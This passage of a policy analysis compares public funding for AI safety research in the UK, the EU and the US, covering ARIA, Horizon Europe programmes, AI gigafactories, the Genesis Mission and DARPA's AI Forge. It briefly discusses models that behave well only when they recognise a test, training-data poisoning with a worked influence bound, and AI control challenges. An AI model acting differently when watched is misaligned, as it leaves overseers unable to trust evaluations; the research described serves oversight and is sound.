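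The awards vary widely in how easily outsiders could check their results. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a method of training models whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution, a prediction other researchers could compare with measurements. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Both components use ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, which helps but does not guarantee safety. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying which rules and incentives could keep AI under control.

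A team at the ELLIS Institute in Germany has two years of funding to study whether models can tell when they are being tested (ELLIS Institute, 2026). If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its measured error rate is a poor guide to its behaviour in use, however independent the testers are.

AISI was less open than ARIA about its change of plan. In February 2026 the government promised a second round of grants that summer. By August, AISI said on its website, without giving a reason, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grants.

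Results are only beginning to appear. One early paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), acknowledges funding from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). It examines a method in which, before the final stage of training, developers train a model on material about how an AI should behave. OpenAI and Anthropic have published research on closely related methods, so the paper is relevant to companies that could act on it. Unlike ARIA's blue teams, however, its researchers did not have to meet a funder's specification or face an appointed red team.

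## European Union funding: from challenge calls to the competitiveness agenda

Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, has a budget of €95.5 billion for 2021 to 2027, according to EUbusiness' *Horizon Europe* (2026). Part of it pays for missions of the kind Mazzucato recommended, part for high-risk technology chosen with the help of DARPA-style managers, and part for research on trustworthy AI. But since 2024, EU leaders have put competitiveness at the centre of their plans for the next programme, and the EU's biggest AI call so far pays for computing power.

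### Five missions, none of them on AI

The European Commission launched five EU Missions in 2021, three years after Mazzucato's report, and none of them concerns AI. Their goals for 2030 are to help at least 150 regions and communities withstand climate change, improve the lives of more than 3 million people through cancer prevention and treatment, restore Europe's oceans and waters, make 100 cities climate-neutral, and set up 100 "living labs" and model sites for healthy soil.

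Boards of outside experts proposed the goals. Commission officials write the calls, a committee of national delegates votes on them, and independent experts score the proposals. Mazzucato had asked for targets that were either binary or quantified, and most of the missions have a number and a date. Some of these targets would be hard to check. An outsider with good data can calculate whether a city is climate-neutral, but 100 living labs could open without any soil becoming healthier. Counting 3 million improved lives would first require agreement on what an improvement is.

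In July 2023 the Commission reviewed the missions and announced that they were on track for 2030 (press release listed by EUbusiness). The evidence then was mostly about enrolment. The Commission had picked 112 cities, 12 of them outside the EU, and more than 300 regional and local authorities had signed the climate adaptation charter, twice the target. By October 2024, 53 cities had also earned a "Mission Label". The Commission gives the label for a credible plan to become climate-neutral and pay for it, so a city can hold one before its emissions fall. In the review, the Commission also called for more money from outside the research budget, since a research grant can pay for a trial of new heating in one district but not for refitting a city.

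An AI mission could go wrong in the same way. If the Commission set a target of 100 companies signing a safety charter by 2030, it might well meet the target without learning how often those companies' AI systems fail.

### The Pathfinder Challenges

The European Innovation Council (EIC), the part of Horizon Europe that funds new technology, is the EU's closest equivalent to DARPA. It employs programme managers from science and business for a few years at a time. They design the Pathfinder Challenges, which are calls for proposals on a chosen topic, with grants of up to about €4 million. Outside experts score the proposals, and a committee that includes the programme manager then selects a portfolio of projects that approach the topic in different ways. A project succeeds if it shows in the laboratory that its idea works.

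In 2021 one of the challenges, "Awareness Inside", required researchers to develop a concept of awareness that would apply to machines as well as people, and to demonstrate that it improved some technology. Such work might be useful for safety, for instance if a robot learned to recognize situations it could not handle. But the call required added value and set no limit on errors, so a team could succeed by making a machine more capable without making it more dependable.

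The programme is also small. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, complained in a 2024 report that Pathfinder had €256 million that year while DARPA had $4.1 billion, and that officials rather than leading scientists ran most of Pathfinder.

### Calls for trustworthy AI

Most EU money for trustworthy AI goes through ordinary Horizon Europe calls. Commission officials draft the calls, and national delegates vote on them. The officials take advice from an industry association in the AI, Data and Robotics Partnership, to which the Commission has committed €1.3 billion. Independent experts score each proposal out of five for excellence, impact and implementation, and a proposal needs at least three on each criterion and ten overall. The winning consortium works to the milestones in its own proposal, and reviewers hired by the Commission check its progress.

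The title of a 2021 Commission call paired "verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency" with "scientific excellence boosting industrial competitiveness". The Commission evidently saw no conflict between the two motives. Outsiders could test for verifiable robustness, but only once someone sets the size of the alterations, *ε*, and the acceptable error rate, *α*. The Commission left those choices to the applicants, as NSF did two years later in its call for safe learning systems, so the results of different consortia are hard to compare.

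### TAILOR and ELSA

The Commission also funds networks that connect existing research groups. TAILOR started in 2020 under Horizon 2020, the previous research programme, and ran for four years with about €12 million. Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University in Sweden coordinated more than 50 partners in about 20 countries. They worked on combining machine learning with explicit reasoning, partly because people can inspect a chain of stated rules more easily than a neural network. They also wrote a research roadmap and a handbook of trustworthy AI, ran summer schools and paid for researchers to visit one another.

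TAILOR's grant, divided equally among 54 partners, would have given each about €55,000 a year, roughly enough for one junior researcher. The five partners in DARPA's HACMS Air Team averaged $800,000 a year each. TAILOR could help people who had other funding work together, but its grant was too small to pay them to build and defend a product.

ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, followed in 2022 with about €7.5 million for three years. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, led 26 founding partners. They ran benchmarks that anyone could enter, and one came close to testing a verifiable safety property.

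In that competition, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, teams trained a model to answer questions about invoices. Several organisations held the invoices and did not pool them. The trained model was not supposed to reveal whether a particular supplier's invoices had been in the training data, because that would show who does business with whom. Write *D* and *D*′ for two sets of training data that differ only in one supplier's invoices, and *M*(*D*) for the model that results from training on *D*. Training includes some randomness, so *M*(*D*) can turn out in many ways. The training method has a privacy budget *η* if, for every set *S* of possible models,

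Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*η* · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*,

where *δ* is a tiny allowance for bad luck. If *η* is small, the model looks almost the same whether or not the supplier was included. Suppose a snooper starts out thinking the two cases equally likely. Ignoring *δ*, studying the model can make the snooper at most

e^*η* / (1 + e^*η*)

sure that the supplier was included. With *η* = 1 this is 73 per cent, and with *η* = 8 it is 99.97 per cent. The organisers set budgets of 1, 4 and 8, and teams had to show mathematically that their training met them. The strictest budget gives real protection. The loosest guarantees almost nothing, although real attacks usually do much worse than the theoretical limit.

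The Commission had not asked for this property in such detail. ELSA's researchers chose it because they knew how to state it, much as Alvey's software engineers had chosen proof.

### What auditors checked

According to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024), the European Court of Auditors found that the EU had spent €600 million less on AI than planned because Horizon Europe started late. The auditors also found that AI projects overlapped and that performance indicators were missing. The Commission did too little to check projects after they ended, and it had no "accurate overview" of the AI projects it had funded.

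Those last two findings matter most for safety. TAILOR's grant ended in 2024 and ELSA's in 2025. Without follow-up checks, the Commission will not find out whether a company or regulator has adopted the projects' methods, and without an overview it cannot calculate what share of its AI funding went to trustworthiness.

The European Court of Auditors tests each year whether beneficiaries of EU research funding have claimed eligible costs. Ufuk Avrupa's *European Court of Auditors has published its annual report* (2025), from a Turkish website on EU research funding, describes a sample of 99 projects, 65 from Horizon 2020 and 34 from Horizon Europe. The auditors found measurable errors in 26 of them, but these tests don't assess the quality of a project's safety results. The Court plans a report in 2027 on how the EU governs Horizon Europe, including who makes the decisions.

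### The Draghi report and InvestAI

Draghi published his report on European competitiveness in September 2024. He called for public and private investment to rise by about €800 billion a year. He treated AI as a prime example of Europe's weak competitiveness, because Europe had no cloud companies on the American scale and US firms dominated large-model development. According to the AI Now Institute, he proposed that leading companies in industries such as cars and telecoms cooperate on AI with protection from antitrust enforcement. The institute notes that similar fears about Japan and the United States led Europe to invest in high technology in the 1970s and 1980s, when ESPRIT began.

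Draghi's agenda was about competitiveness, but some of his proposals came from mission-oriented funding. He wanted Pathfinder rebuilt along the lines of the ARPA agencies, with more money and more expert managers.

In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion of public and private investment in AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running AI models. In April the Commission adopted its AI Continent plan, which covered computing, data, the use of AI in industry, skills and simpler rules. In October it promised about €1 billion to speed up the adoption of AI. In November it set out to postpone parts of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, partly because standards bodies were late in producing the technical standards that companies needed. The postponement also put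 off the date when companies would have to show outsiders that their high-risk systems were safe.

### The gigafactory call

On 30 July 2026 the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the body through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers, invited bids for AI gigafactories. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports that up to four projects could receive €500 million each from the EU, and three larger ones €1 billion each. The EU would contribute at most €5 billion, and participating countries would add their own funding. The EU hopes for more than €30 billion in total investment, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*.

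EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) is more exact on some points than the 2021 robustness call. A moderate-sized gigafactory needs the computing power of at least 75,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and a larger one at least 100,000. JUPITER, the most powerful of the EU's existing "AI factories", has about 24,000. Bidders compete on price per chip-hour, and an annex sets out how to compare different chips. Anyone with access to the finished building could check whether it meets the minimum.

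EuroHPC JU also wants each gigafactory to be "a facility of secure and trustworthy AI", which it explains mainly in terms of law and control. Operators must keep data within the legal boundaries of the EU, answer to the courts of a member state, and shield the facility's management from outside interference. An entity under EU control must lead each bid. Officials can check these conditions too, and will examine who owns and controls the companies. But the conditions apply to the facility and its owners. A gigafactory could meet all of them and still produce a model that gives dangerous medical advice 30 per cent of the time, and it would be up to the AI Act or the buyer to stop it.

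EuroHPC JU's staff and independent experts rank the bids, and its governing board makes the awards. The call was to close on 12 November 2026, but according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the first group of bidders now has until 4 February 2027 because some countries need more time to approve their share of the money. The second group, which ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* identifies as the larger projects, had until 3 December. The EU had expected to announce awards around the start of 2027, which now looks very unlikely for the first group. EuroHPC JU was right to extend the deadline without changing the published requirements.

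### The proposed Competitiveness Fund

The EU's current seven-year budget ends in 2027. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a European Competitiveness Fund for 2028 to 2034, which would merge 14 existing funding instruments and have a budget of €234.3 billion. A new Horizon Europe would run alongside it with €175 billion, nearly twice its current budget before adjusting for inflation. Some reports, such as Agence Europe's *European Competitiveness Fund and Horizon Europe*, give €410 billion for the Fund, apparently because that figure includes Horizon Europe.

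The Fund would have four "policy windows": clean industry; health, biotechnology and farming; digital leadership; and resilience, security, defence and space. A diagram in the European Court of Auditors' (2026) opinion on the proposal shows the same four headings in the second pillar of the new Horizon Europe, under "competitiveness". The EU Missions are in the same pillar, under "society". By the Commission's figures, the competitiveness part would get about €68 billion and the society part about €7.6 billion. A mission on AI safety would have to compete for the smaller sum. But the Commission also wants to make the EIC larger and more like an ARPA agency, as Draghi suggested, so one mission-oriented funder could benefit from a budget built around competitiveness.

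These figures are still under negotiation. The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, adopted partial positions on both proposals in June 2026 but left the amounts to the talks on the overall budget, according to ERA-LEARN's *Council agrees on position on European Competitiveness Fund (ECF)* (2026) and ERA Portal Austria's *Council agrees its position on Horizon Europe 2028-2034* (2026). The country that chairs the Council drafts the compromise, a job that passed from Cyprus to Ireland that summer.

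| Who proposed it | Horizon Europe, 2028–2034 | Competitiveness Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, July 2025 | €175 billion | €234.3 billion |
| Cyprus, June 2026 | €167.9 billion | about 4 per cent below the Commission |
| Ireland, October 2026 | part of a 12.8 per cent cut to competitiveness spending | part of the same cut |
| Parliament's industry committee, November 2026 | €200 billion | €264.35 billion |

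The amounts are in current prices, which include expected inflation. The Commission's €175 billion is €154.9 billion in 2025 prices. The Cypriot figures come from Science|Business' *Council budget proposal for the Framework Programme comes 4% below Commission's starting*.

The Irish draft would cut the whole budget by 8 per cent, or €141 billion, and spare farming and regional aid more than competitiveness, according to Euronews' *EU budget* (2026). The European Parliament's negotiators rejected it within days. One of them said it "cannot be the starting point for an agreement", according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget battle intensifies as Parliament rejects Irish Presidency draft* (2026). On 10 November the Parliament's industry committee backed the larger Fund by 61 votes to 13 and voted to open talks with the governments, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back €30b budget increase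 to tackle EU's critical energy and defence* (2026). Later that month the full Parliament debated the long-term budget, which needs the agreement of every government and an absolute majority of the Parliament's members.

*Parliament delivers on Draghi with €200bn Research Programme* (EPP Group, 2026), a statement by the Parliament's centre-right group, presents the demand for €200 billion as Draghi's recommendation. Seven university associations want the same sum for a different reason. In *Investing In What Makes Europe Strong* (EUA, 2026), they ask for protected research funding and for each programme to keep its own purpose.

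### Who would write the calls

The dispute over who writes the calls may matter more for safety than the dispute over money. The Commission proposed a single work programme for the Fund and the second pillar of Horizon Europe, which would set priorities for both research and industrial investment. The Parliament opposes this, according to Martel Innovate's *EU Council agrees negotiating position on next research framwork programme FP10*. Agence Europe's *Persistent disagreements among EU27 on operation of post-2027 Horizon Europe programme* reported that research ministers were still divided in May 2026 over how far to subordinate Horizon Europe to the Fund. The Council's June position would give national governments a central role in setting the Fund's priorities, according to Science|Business's *Council agreement on Competitiveness Fund would give EU governments a central role*.

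Christian Ehler, the Parliament's lead negotiator on Horizon Europe, wants two councils of independent experts to oversee the programme, one for competitiveness and one for societal challenges. According to EERA, an alliance of energy research organisations, he thinks civil servants can lack the expertise to design calls.

The earlier cases give Ehler some support. DARPA could ask for a theorem in HACMS because its managers knew which theorems were within reach, and Alvey paid for formal methods because Rob Witty already understood them. But the experts need the relevant knowledge. A competitiveness council of industrialists might know a great deal about chips and markets and still not think to ask for an error bound.

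### Money for computing and money for safety

Given the auditors' findings on the Commission's records, nobody can say exactly how much the EU spends on AI safety, but the amounts for individual programmes differ widely.

| Programme | Main purpose | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| InvestAI's gigafactory goal, 2025 | Computing | €20 billion, public and private |
| Gigafactory call, 2026 | Computing | up to €5 billion from the EU |
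| Apply AI strategy, 2025 | Adoption | €1 billion |
| Testing facilities in four industries, from 2023 | Testing AI products before sale | over €220 million, EU and national |
| TAILOR, 2020–2024 | Trustworthy AI research | €12 million |
| AI Office tender, 2025 | Tests for dangerous abilities of general AI models | €9 million |
| ELSA, 2022–2025 | Safe and secure AI research | €7.5 million |

The EU's share of the gigafactory call is about 175 times the total of the last three rows. This ratio exaggerates the difference in priorities, because data centres cost more to build than mathematicians cost to employ, the three rows leave out the many smaller Horizon Europe projects on robustness and explanation, and safety researchers also need computers. Even if safety funding were ten times the total in those rows, the ratio would still be more than 17 to 1.

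The smallest sums may be more useful than some larger ones. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, is using a tender to pay contractors to build tests for risks such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control. The Office has the legal power to act on what it learns, which makes the tender more like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's research than like TAILOR.

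The EU also has a precedent for protecting research money inside an industrial budget. When it widened EuroHPC JU's remit to cover gigafactories, it moved €160 million of Horizon Europe's quantum research money into the joint undertaking. A Council of the EU (2025) document describes stronger safeguards to keep that money for early-stage quantum research. Governments could write similar safeguards for AI safety funding.

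### Conditions on subsidies

Critics of the new policy want the EU to attach conditions to its money. *What the European Commission's focus on AI industrial policy means*, a commentary from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens, calls for climate, labour and accountability conditions, with trade unions and affected communities involved in drafting them. Its main example is the European Chips Act, which subsidised semiconductor factories. The Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations found that governments had granted these subsidies without social or environmental conditions and had kept the public out of the negotiations. In the United States, by contrast, companies asking for $150 million or more under the CHIPS Act had to submit plans for their workers' child care.

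The AI Now Institute, on whose work the commentary draws, warns that if Europe spends without a clear public purpose, the money may go to contradictory projects, to the large companies that already dominate AI, or to surveillance. The gigafactory plans give some support to the second worry. According to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, the Commission signed letters of intent with three American chip companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to ensure that bidders can get hardware. Much of a subsidy meant to make Europe independent will therefore probably be spent on American chips.

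These critics say little about technical safety, but their argument also applies to it. A funder could require any company that trains a large model in a subsidised gigafactory to let outside testers attack the model and to publish what they find. The usual objection is that conditions deter bidders and cause delays, and Draghi thought that European firms already faced too many rules. But EuroHPC JU already imposes demanding conditions on ownership, data and energy efficiency, evidently because its officials care enough about the results to think the conditions are worth the trouble. A vague safety condition, such as a promise of "trustworthy" models, would be worse than none because it would add paperwork without giving anyone something to check.

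The Commission argues that Europe cannot shape a technology it does not build. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, calls access to large-scale computing "a strategic necessity for Europe" in W.Media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment*. If the leading models all come from abroad, European hospitals and ministries will depend on decisions made elsewhere, and Europeans will have little say in what developers build or how they test it. EuroHPC JU adds that companies and public bodies will not move their most sensitive work to a service under the jurisdiction of foreign courts.

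The claim is too strong if taken literally. Britain's nuclear inspectors, for example, insisted on formal verification of Sizewell B's shutdown software, which was American. The AI Act likewise applies to foreign developers that sell their models in Europe. Still, a regulator can only enforce rules it can check, and testing a large model takes computers and people who understand how such models work. A region with no AI industry would find both harder to get.

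European companies may also be able to compete on trust. The AI Now Institute found that many European AI companies had stopped trying to match the largest American models and were instead advertising compliance, control and trustworthiness, and that a small industry of auditors was growing around them. If hospitals and banks pay extra for independently tested systems, competitiveness funding could pay for verifiable safety properties even without a mission-oriented programme. The institute also warns that companies that make money from compliance have a reason to press for interpretations of the law that suit them.

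The gigafactory contracts offer a cheap way to help the testers. EuroHPC JU and the participating countries will buy a guaranteed share of each facility's computing time, and they could give some of it to outside researchers who test models. One per cent of the time on a facility with 100,000 chips equals 1,000 chips running all year. At an assumed price of €2 per chip-hour, that would be worth about €17.5 million a year, more than TAILOR received in four years.

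## The Genesis Mission and AI Forge: two programmes under one US strategy

The EU is still negotiating how far its research money should serve competitiveness. The United States chose competitiveness in July 2025, when the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan whose stated aim is to beat every other country in AI. Two research programmes now carry out parts of that plan. The Genesis Mission uses AI to speed up science, and AI Forge is meant to fund university research on making AI easier to understand, control and defend against attack.

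### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* describes the United States as being in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan is to win through faster innovation, more data centres and power stations, and exports of American AI. It sets no date or standard for when the race would be over, so the plan as a whole is competitiveness-driven.

The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), nevertheless has a section on safety research. Officials wrote that even experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes AI hard to predict and therefore hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. They recommended a programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, which DARPA would lead with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They also proposed hackathons in which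 academics would test AI systems for weaknesses. A separate item gave priority to research that advances AI's capabilities.

The White House asked for safety research because unpredictable systems limit what the armed forces can do with AI. A government that wants to dominate has a reason to fund reliability where unreliable systems hinder its own goals, but less reason where the harm falls on others.

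Regulation was an important source of demand for checkable safety in earlier cases, from reactor cooling to Sizewell B's software. The plan weakens that source. Officials asked agencies to identify and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI regulations when deciding whether to give it AI funding. They did suggest that regulators could use evaluations when applying existing law.

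Outside researchers mostly welcomed the safety items. LawAI, a legal research institute, thought the interpretability and control actions were useful for the security of the most advanced systems. Joe O'Brien of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, wanted DARPA to add subjects that industry neglects, such as interactions between AI systems. Raj Korpan was more critical in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, arguing that the administration was gutting NSF while relying on it to carry out much of the plan.

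CAISI, the third partner, replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the House Science Committee (2026) describes it as a centre of expertise that tests the most advanced American and foreign models. Under the Action Plan, it was to help write guidelines for agencies that evaluate AI, hold at least two meetings a year for evaluators, help set security standards for data centres that handle secrets, and check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

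In AI Forge, CAISI advises on the research agenda. It could be more useful at the end of a project, because it can take a good test from a university and run it on models from many developers. But NIST's main framework for managing AI risks is voluntary, and unlike the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, CAISI cannot refuse a licence to a company that fails a test.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025) directed the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. AI agents would use the platform to test hypotheses and run experiments. According to AIP, a publisher of science policy news, the department named energy dominance, discovery science and national security as the three aims.

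The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project but sets no date for solving any challenge. It gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them. It also required the platform to meet security requirements that fit its "national security and competitiveness mission", a phrase that combines the aims of the two kinds of funding.

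In *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) point out that an executive order cannot create money or legal powers. Congress had already given the Department of Energy $150 million for AI models for science. In March 2026 the department invited applications for $293.76 million in a call named *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2026). Small teams could win $500,000 to $750,000 for a nine-month first phase. The department envisaged three-year second-phase awards three to five times as large.

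The first awards came in July 2026. UW–Madison (2026) announced five projects, on subjects from nuclear fusion to critical minerals. Brooks (2026), in *Multiple USC-led projects receive U.S. Department of Energy Genesis Mission awards*, counted six involving the University of Southern California, which leads three of them. Watry (2026), in *UC Davis Researchers Selected for Landmark DOE Genesis Mission Awards*, reported that five researchers at the University of California, Davis also received awards.

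On 8 October the Department of Energy added 12 second-phase projects worth $159 million and six first-phase projects, bringing the first year's total to 297 projects. The second-phase awards average about $13 million, more than three times the largest award the call had suggested. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) describes one team that will build a simulated copy of a fusion device and another that will design enzymes. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory will lead work on AI that runs particle accelerators autonomously, "faster and more efficiently".

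### Safety in the Genesis call

The department judges first-phase projects by their potential for "AI advantage". A team might show that its AI predicts better, shortens experiments or improves with more data, and it may propose its own measures of success. According to MIT's (2026) summary of the department's webinar, reviewers consider innovation, AI advantage, relevance to the department's mission and the strength of the team. Safety is not a separate criterion. Every award also undergoes a research, technology and economic security review, but that review concerns who might obtain the technology.

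Some of the 21 topics do mention safety. In one, on the flow of fluids through energy equipment, the department wants AI to speed up design by 5 to 10 times, cut operating inefficiencies by 15 to 25 per cent, and "significantly enhance safety and reliability". Only the last goal has no number, so a team could tell whether it had met the first two but not how much safer a turbine or a reactor's cooling system had to become.

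The electricity grid topic has a number for reliability. The department hopes for decisions 20 to 100 times faster and an improvement of at least 10 per cent in cost and reliability. An outsider can measure how long customers go without power, but a short test of an average can miss rare disasters. Suppose customers lose power for 100 minutes a year, and an AI tool cuts this to 85. The tool also has a fault that causes a two-day blackout once every 50 years. Two days is 2,880 minutes, so the fault adds

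2,880 / 50 ≈ 58 minutes

to the yearly average, which is really 143 minutes. A three-year project has only about a 6 per cent chance of seeing that blackout. In the other 94 per cent of cases, the team would report a 15 per cent improvement from a tool that makes the grid less reliable.

The department took some precautions against this. Teams that model the grid should describe their uncertainties rigorously, and tools that advise operators should let them understand and check the advice. Teams in both areas must spend at least a fifth of their effort on demonstrations and include an electricity industry partner that has real data. ARIA cancelled its own plan to try AI on physical infrastructure, so Genesis may now produce more evidence about AI on real grids. However, Genesis teams don't have to prove any limit on blackout risk, although ARIA had wanted such a proof.

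The clearest demand for a verifiable safety property is in a topic on cybersecurity. Applicants can propose tools that attack and then strengthen scientific AI models, and they must use benchmarks to show how well the defence works and how much accuracy the models lose. Another topic asks for AI coding tools that guarantee numerically correct results, because a simulation with a subtle error can mislead scientists for years. Outsiders could check whether projects meet either requirement. The department could have extended the benchmark requirement to every project in which AI controls equipment, at little cost.

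Sokhansanj and Arnold also warn that tools for designing useful organisms may help someone make harmful ones. In May 2025 the White House ordered new rules for high-risk biological research, but several were unfinished when Genesis began. The Genesis order covers cybersecurity, classified information and the vetting of users, so it may keep some dangerous tools away from unvetted users. It also requires a yearly report, first due in November 2026, on the platform, scientific advances and commercial results, but does not require the report to cover errors or accidents.

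The department will use a "go/no-go" process to decide which first-phase projects continue. Teams must apply for the next phase by 17 December 2026, less than five months after the first July announcements. They will therefore apply before their nine months are over, probably with their best early results.

### AI Forge's 15 challenges

DARPA began by asking the likely users what they needed. At a workshop in January 2026, it brought together eight frontier developers, chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials. They agreed on 15 research challenges, which DARPA's *AI Forge* sets out in three groups of five. DARPA plans to update the list every six months. The report does not name the eight developers.

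| Interpretability | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|
| Find the internal mechanisms that cause a decision, so that operators can predict behaviour | Build models that withstand corrupted training data |
| Trace failures that develop over many steps, without access to the model's internals | Defend against attackers, including other AI systems, that learn from repeated attempts |
| Produce explanations automatically and keep checking that they are true | Keep groups of AI agents working when an enemy has taken over some of them |
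| Explain why an AI agent took a series of actions | Protect systems that go on learning while in use |
| Judge scientific work by AI that surpasses human experts | Agree on measures of robustness that officials can use for certification |

The five control challenges concern keeping AI systems within the limits their operators set, and under human oversight as the systems become more capable.

DARPA's earlier Explainable AI programme tested explanations mainly on users. In AI Forge, DARPA warns that automatic explanations can be fluent but wrong, and asks for ways to verify them. It also wants interpretability to support predictions of how a model will behave under stress, and outsiders could test those predictions. AI Forge's challenge on groups of agents is close to what O'Brien had requested.

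Most of the challenges are still questions, without the theorem that DARPA required in HACMS or the 5 per cent standard in AIQ. Each team will have to turn its question into a claim that others can check. For corrupted training data, DARPA suggests methods that "verifiably bound the influence" of suspect files. The privacy budget *η* from the European competition on invoices gives one such bound. If a single file can change the probability of any training result by a factor of at most e^*η*, then *k* files can change it by a factor of at most e^(*kη*). Suppose a model trained on clean data would give a dangerous answer with probability *p*. An attacker who plants *k* files can raise this to at most

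e^(*kη*) · *p*.

With *η* = 0.1 and *p* = 1 in 1,000, ten planted files raise the limit to about 2.7 in 1,000. With seventy files, the limit exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. DARPA notes that a very small, constant number of planted files may be enough to compromise a model trained on a huge collection. A useful result would have to hold for more files than this and leave the model accurate enough to be worth using.

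### From abstract to demonstration

DARPA publicly launched the programme on 1 June 2026 with the announcement *AI Forge* (2026). It asked universities to describe their expertise by 22 June, and nearly 130 replied. They now belong to a forum that the non-profit Riverside Research administers.

GovSignals, the company that runs the forum's website, explains the process in *About AI Forge*. In each cycle, a university may submit one abstract of up to five pages on one challenge. A Governing Council chooses some of the teams to present at a Pitch Day, then picks the winners. The winners receive contracts for 12-month "Project Ventures", which end with a demonstration to the council. The forum expects a new cycle about every six months, and losing teams can revise their ideas and try again.

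In the first cycle, each venture was capped at $1.5 million. DARPA's earlier request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), had mentioned $750,000 to $3 million or more, with several awards a year. Teams can separately request computing power and access to frontier models, which few universities could afford on this scale. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project.

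Universities are expected to release their results under permissive open-source licences, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and change the software. This will help outsiders check the results and let companies that did not attend the workshop use them.

AI Forge had yet to show any research by autumn 2026. In late August, GovSignals' site listed 129 participating institutions but no active ventures or published results. In late October, 15 months after the Action Plan, DARPA's page for the programme still listed no awards. The Department of Energy made its first awards only eight months after the Genesis order. The comparison is a little unfair, because the department already had national laboratories and money from Congress, while DARPA had to set up a forum first.

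### Money, tests and users

| | Genesis Mission | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $293.76 million in the 2026 call; $159 million for 12 projects in October | At most $1.5 million per project in the first cycle |
| Aim | Faster or better science | AI that operators can understand, control and defend |
| Who sets the measure | Mostly the research team, within its topic | The team, in answer to a common challenge |
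| Who judges the result | The department and its reviewers | The Governing Council |
| Intended users | Laboratories, universities and companies | Defence and intelligence agencies, and frontier developers |

The October awards alone would pay for 106 AI Forge projects at the cap. Even if DARPA made ten awards a year, they would cost at most $15 million, about a twentieth of the Genesis call. As with Europe's data centres, equipment costs explain part of the gap, but the gap also means the government is putting AI into laboratories and power grids much faster than it is learning how to check such systems.

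Both programmes are weaker on testing than the best earlier ones. DARPA hired a red team for HACMS and separate evaluators for AIQ. The forum's description of the AI Forge process includes no outside tester. The council that chooses a team also watches its final demonstration and may want its choices to look good. Open licences partly make up for this, because a rival university can attack the software after release. DARPA could also ask CAISI, which already tests models, to repeat each team's main experiment.

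AI Forge is better placed to get its results used. The agencies that helped to write the challenges can try the results, and the frontier developers can build them into their models. Genesis teams are expected, when practical, to put their models and data on the shared platform, where other authorised researchers can find them. Scientists will use a tool that saves them time, so the capability work will probably spread quickly. The tools from the cybersecurity topic will spread only if the department requires other teams to use them, since hardening a model takes effort and may reduce its accuracy.

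### Whether safety research lacks a commercial payoff

DARPA justifies AI Forge as a response to a market failure. Its report argues that the 15 challenges "lack immediate commercial payoff", so companies underfund them, but it gives no figures for what companies spend on them.

The claim does not hold for every item on the list. Any company that sells a chatbot loses customers when attackers manipulate it, so developers already have a commercial reason to defend against persistent attackers. Unpredictable answers are a problem for ordinary buyers too. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, remarked that they make generative AI hard to trust even when the stakes are low, and cited a Marine Corps manual. On its programme page, DARPA offers companies a chance to gain credibility in national security and to help shape how officials verify AI, both of which are worth money to a company that wants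 government contracts.

The claim is more convincing for other challenges. Common measures of robustness would help buyers compare products, but a developer whose model scores badly would not want them. Tools that trace a failure without access to the model's internals mainly help customers, investigators and regulators, who may use them to blame the developer. Some methods would help every developer, but no single company could keep the benefit to itself. If a method costs $10 million and is worth $5 million to each of eight companies, none of them will pay for it alone, although together they would gain a net $30 million. DARPA calls such research "pre-competitive", as Alvey's managers did.

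A more careful justification would therefore treat each challenge separately. DARPA could spend most on the work that developers have reason to avoid, and ask companies to share the cost of the rest. The workshop may have made this harder, since the companies helped to choose the questions and had more reason to suggest research they wanted than tests that might embarrass them. DARPA also told universities that company representatives might see their submissions. Developers' advice is valuable because academics who have never worked with a frontier model can easily study the wrong problem. But the public cannot tell which challenges the companies proposed or whether they kept any off the list.

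### The military as a customer

A military buyer can demand more than most commercial buyers. DARPA wants systems that work under deliberate attack and when lives are at stake, and that can pass certification. An office can tolerate a model that is wrong 2 per cent of the time, but an air defence crew may not be able to. The armed forces can also fund tests that have no commercial market and reject products that fail them.

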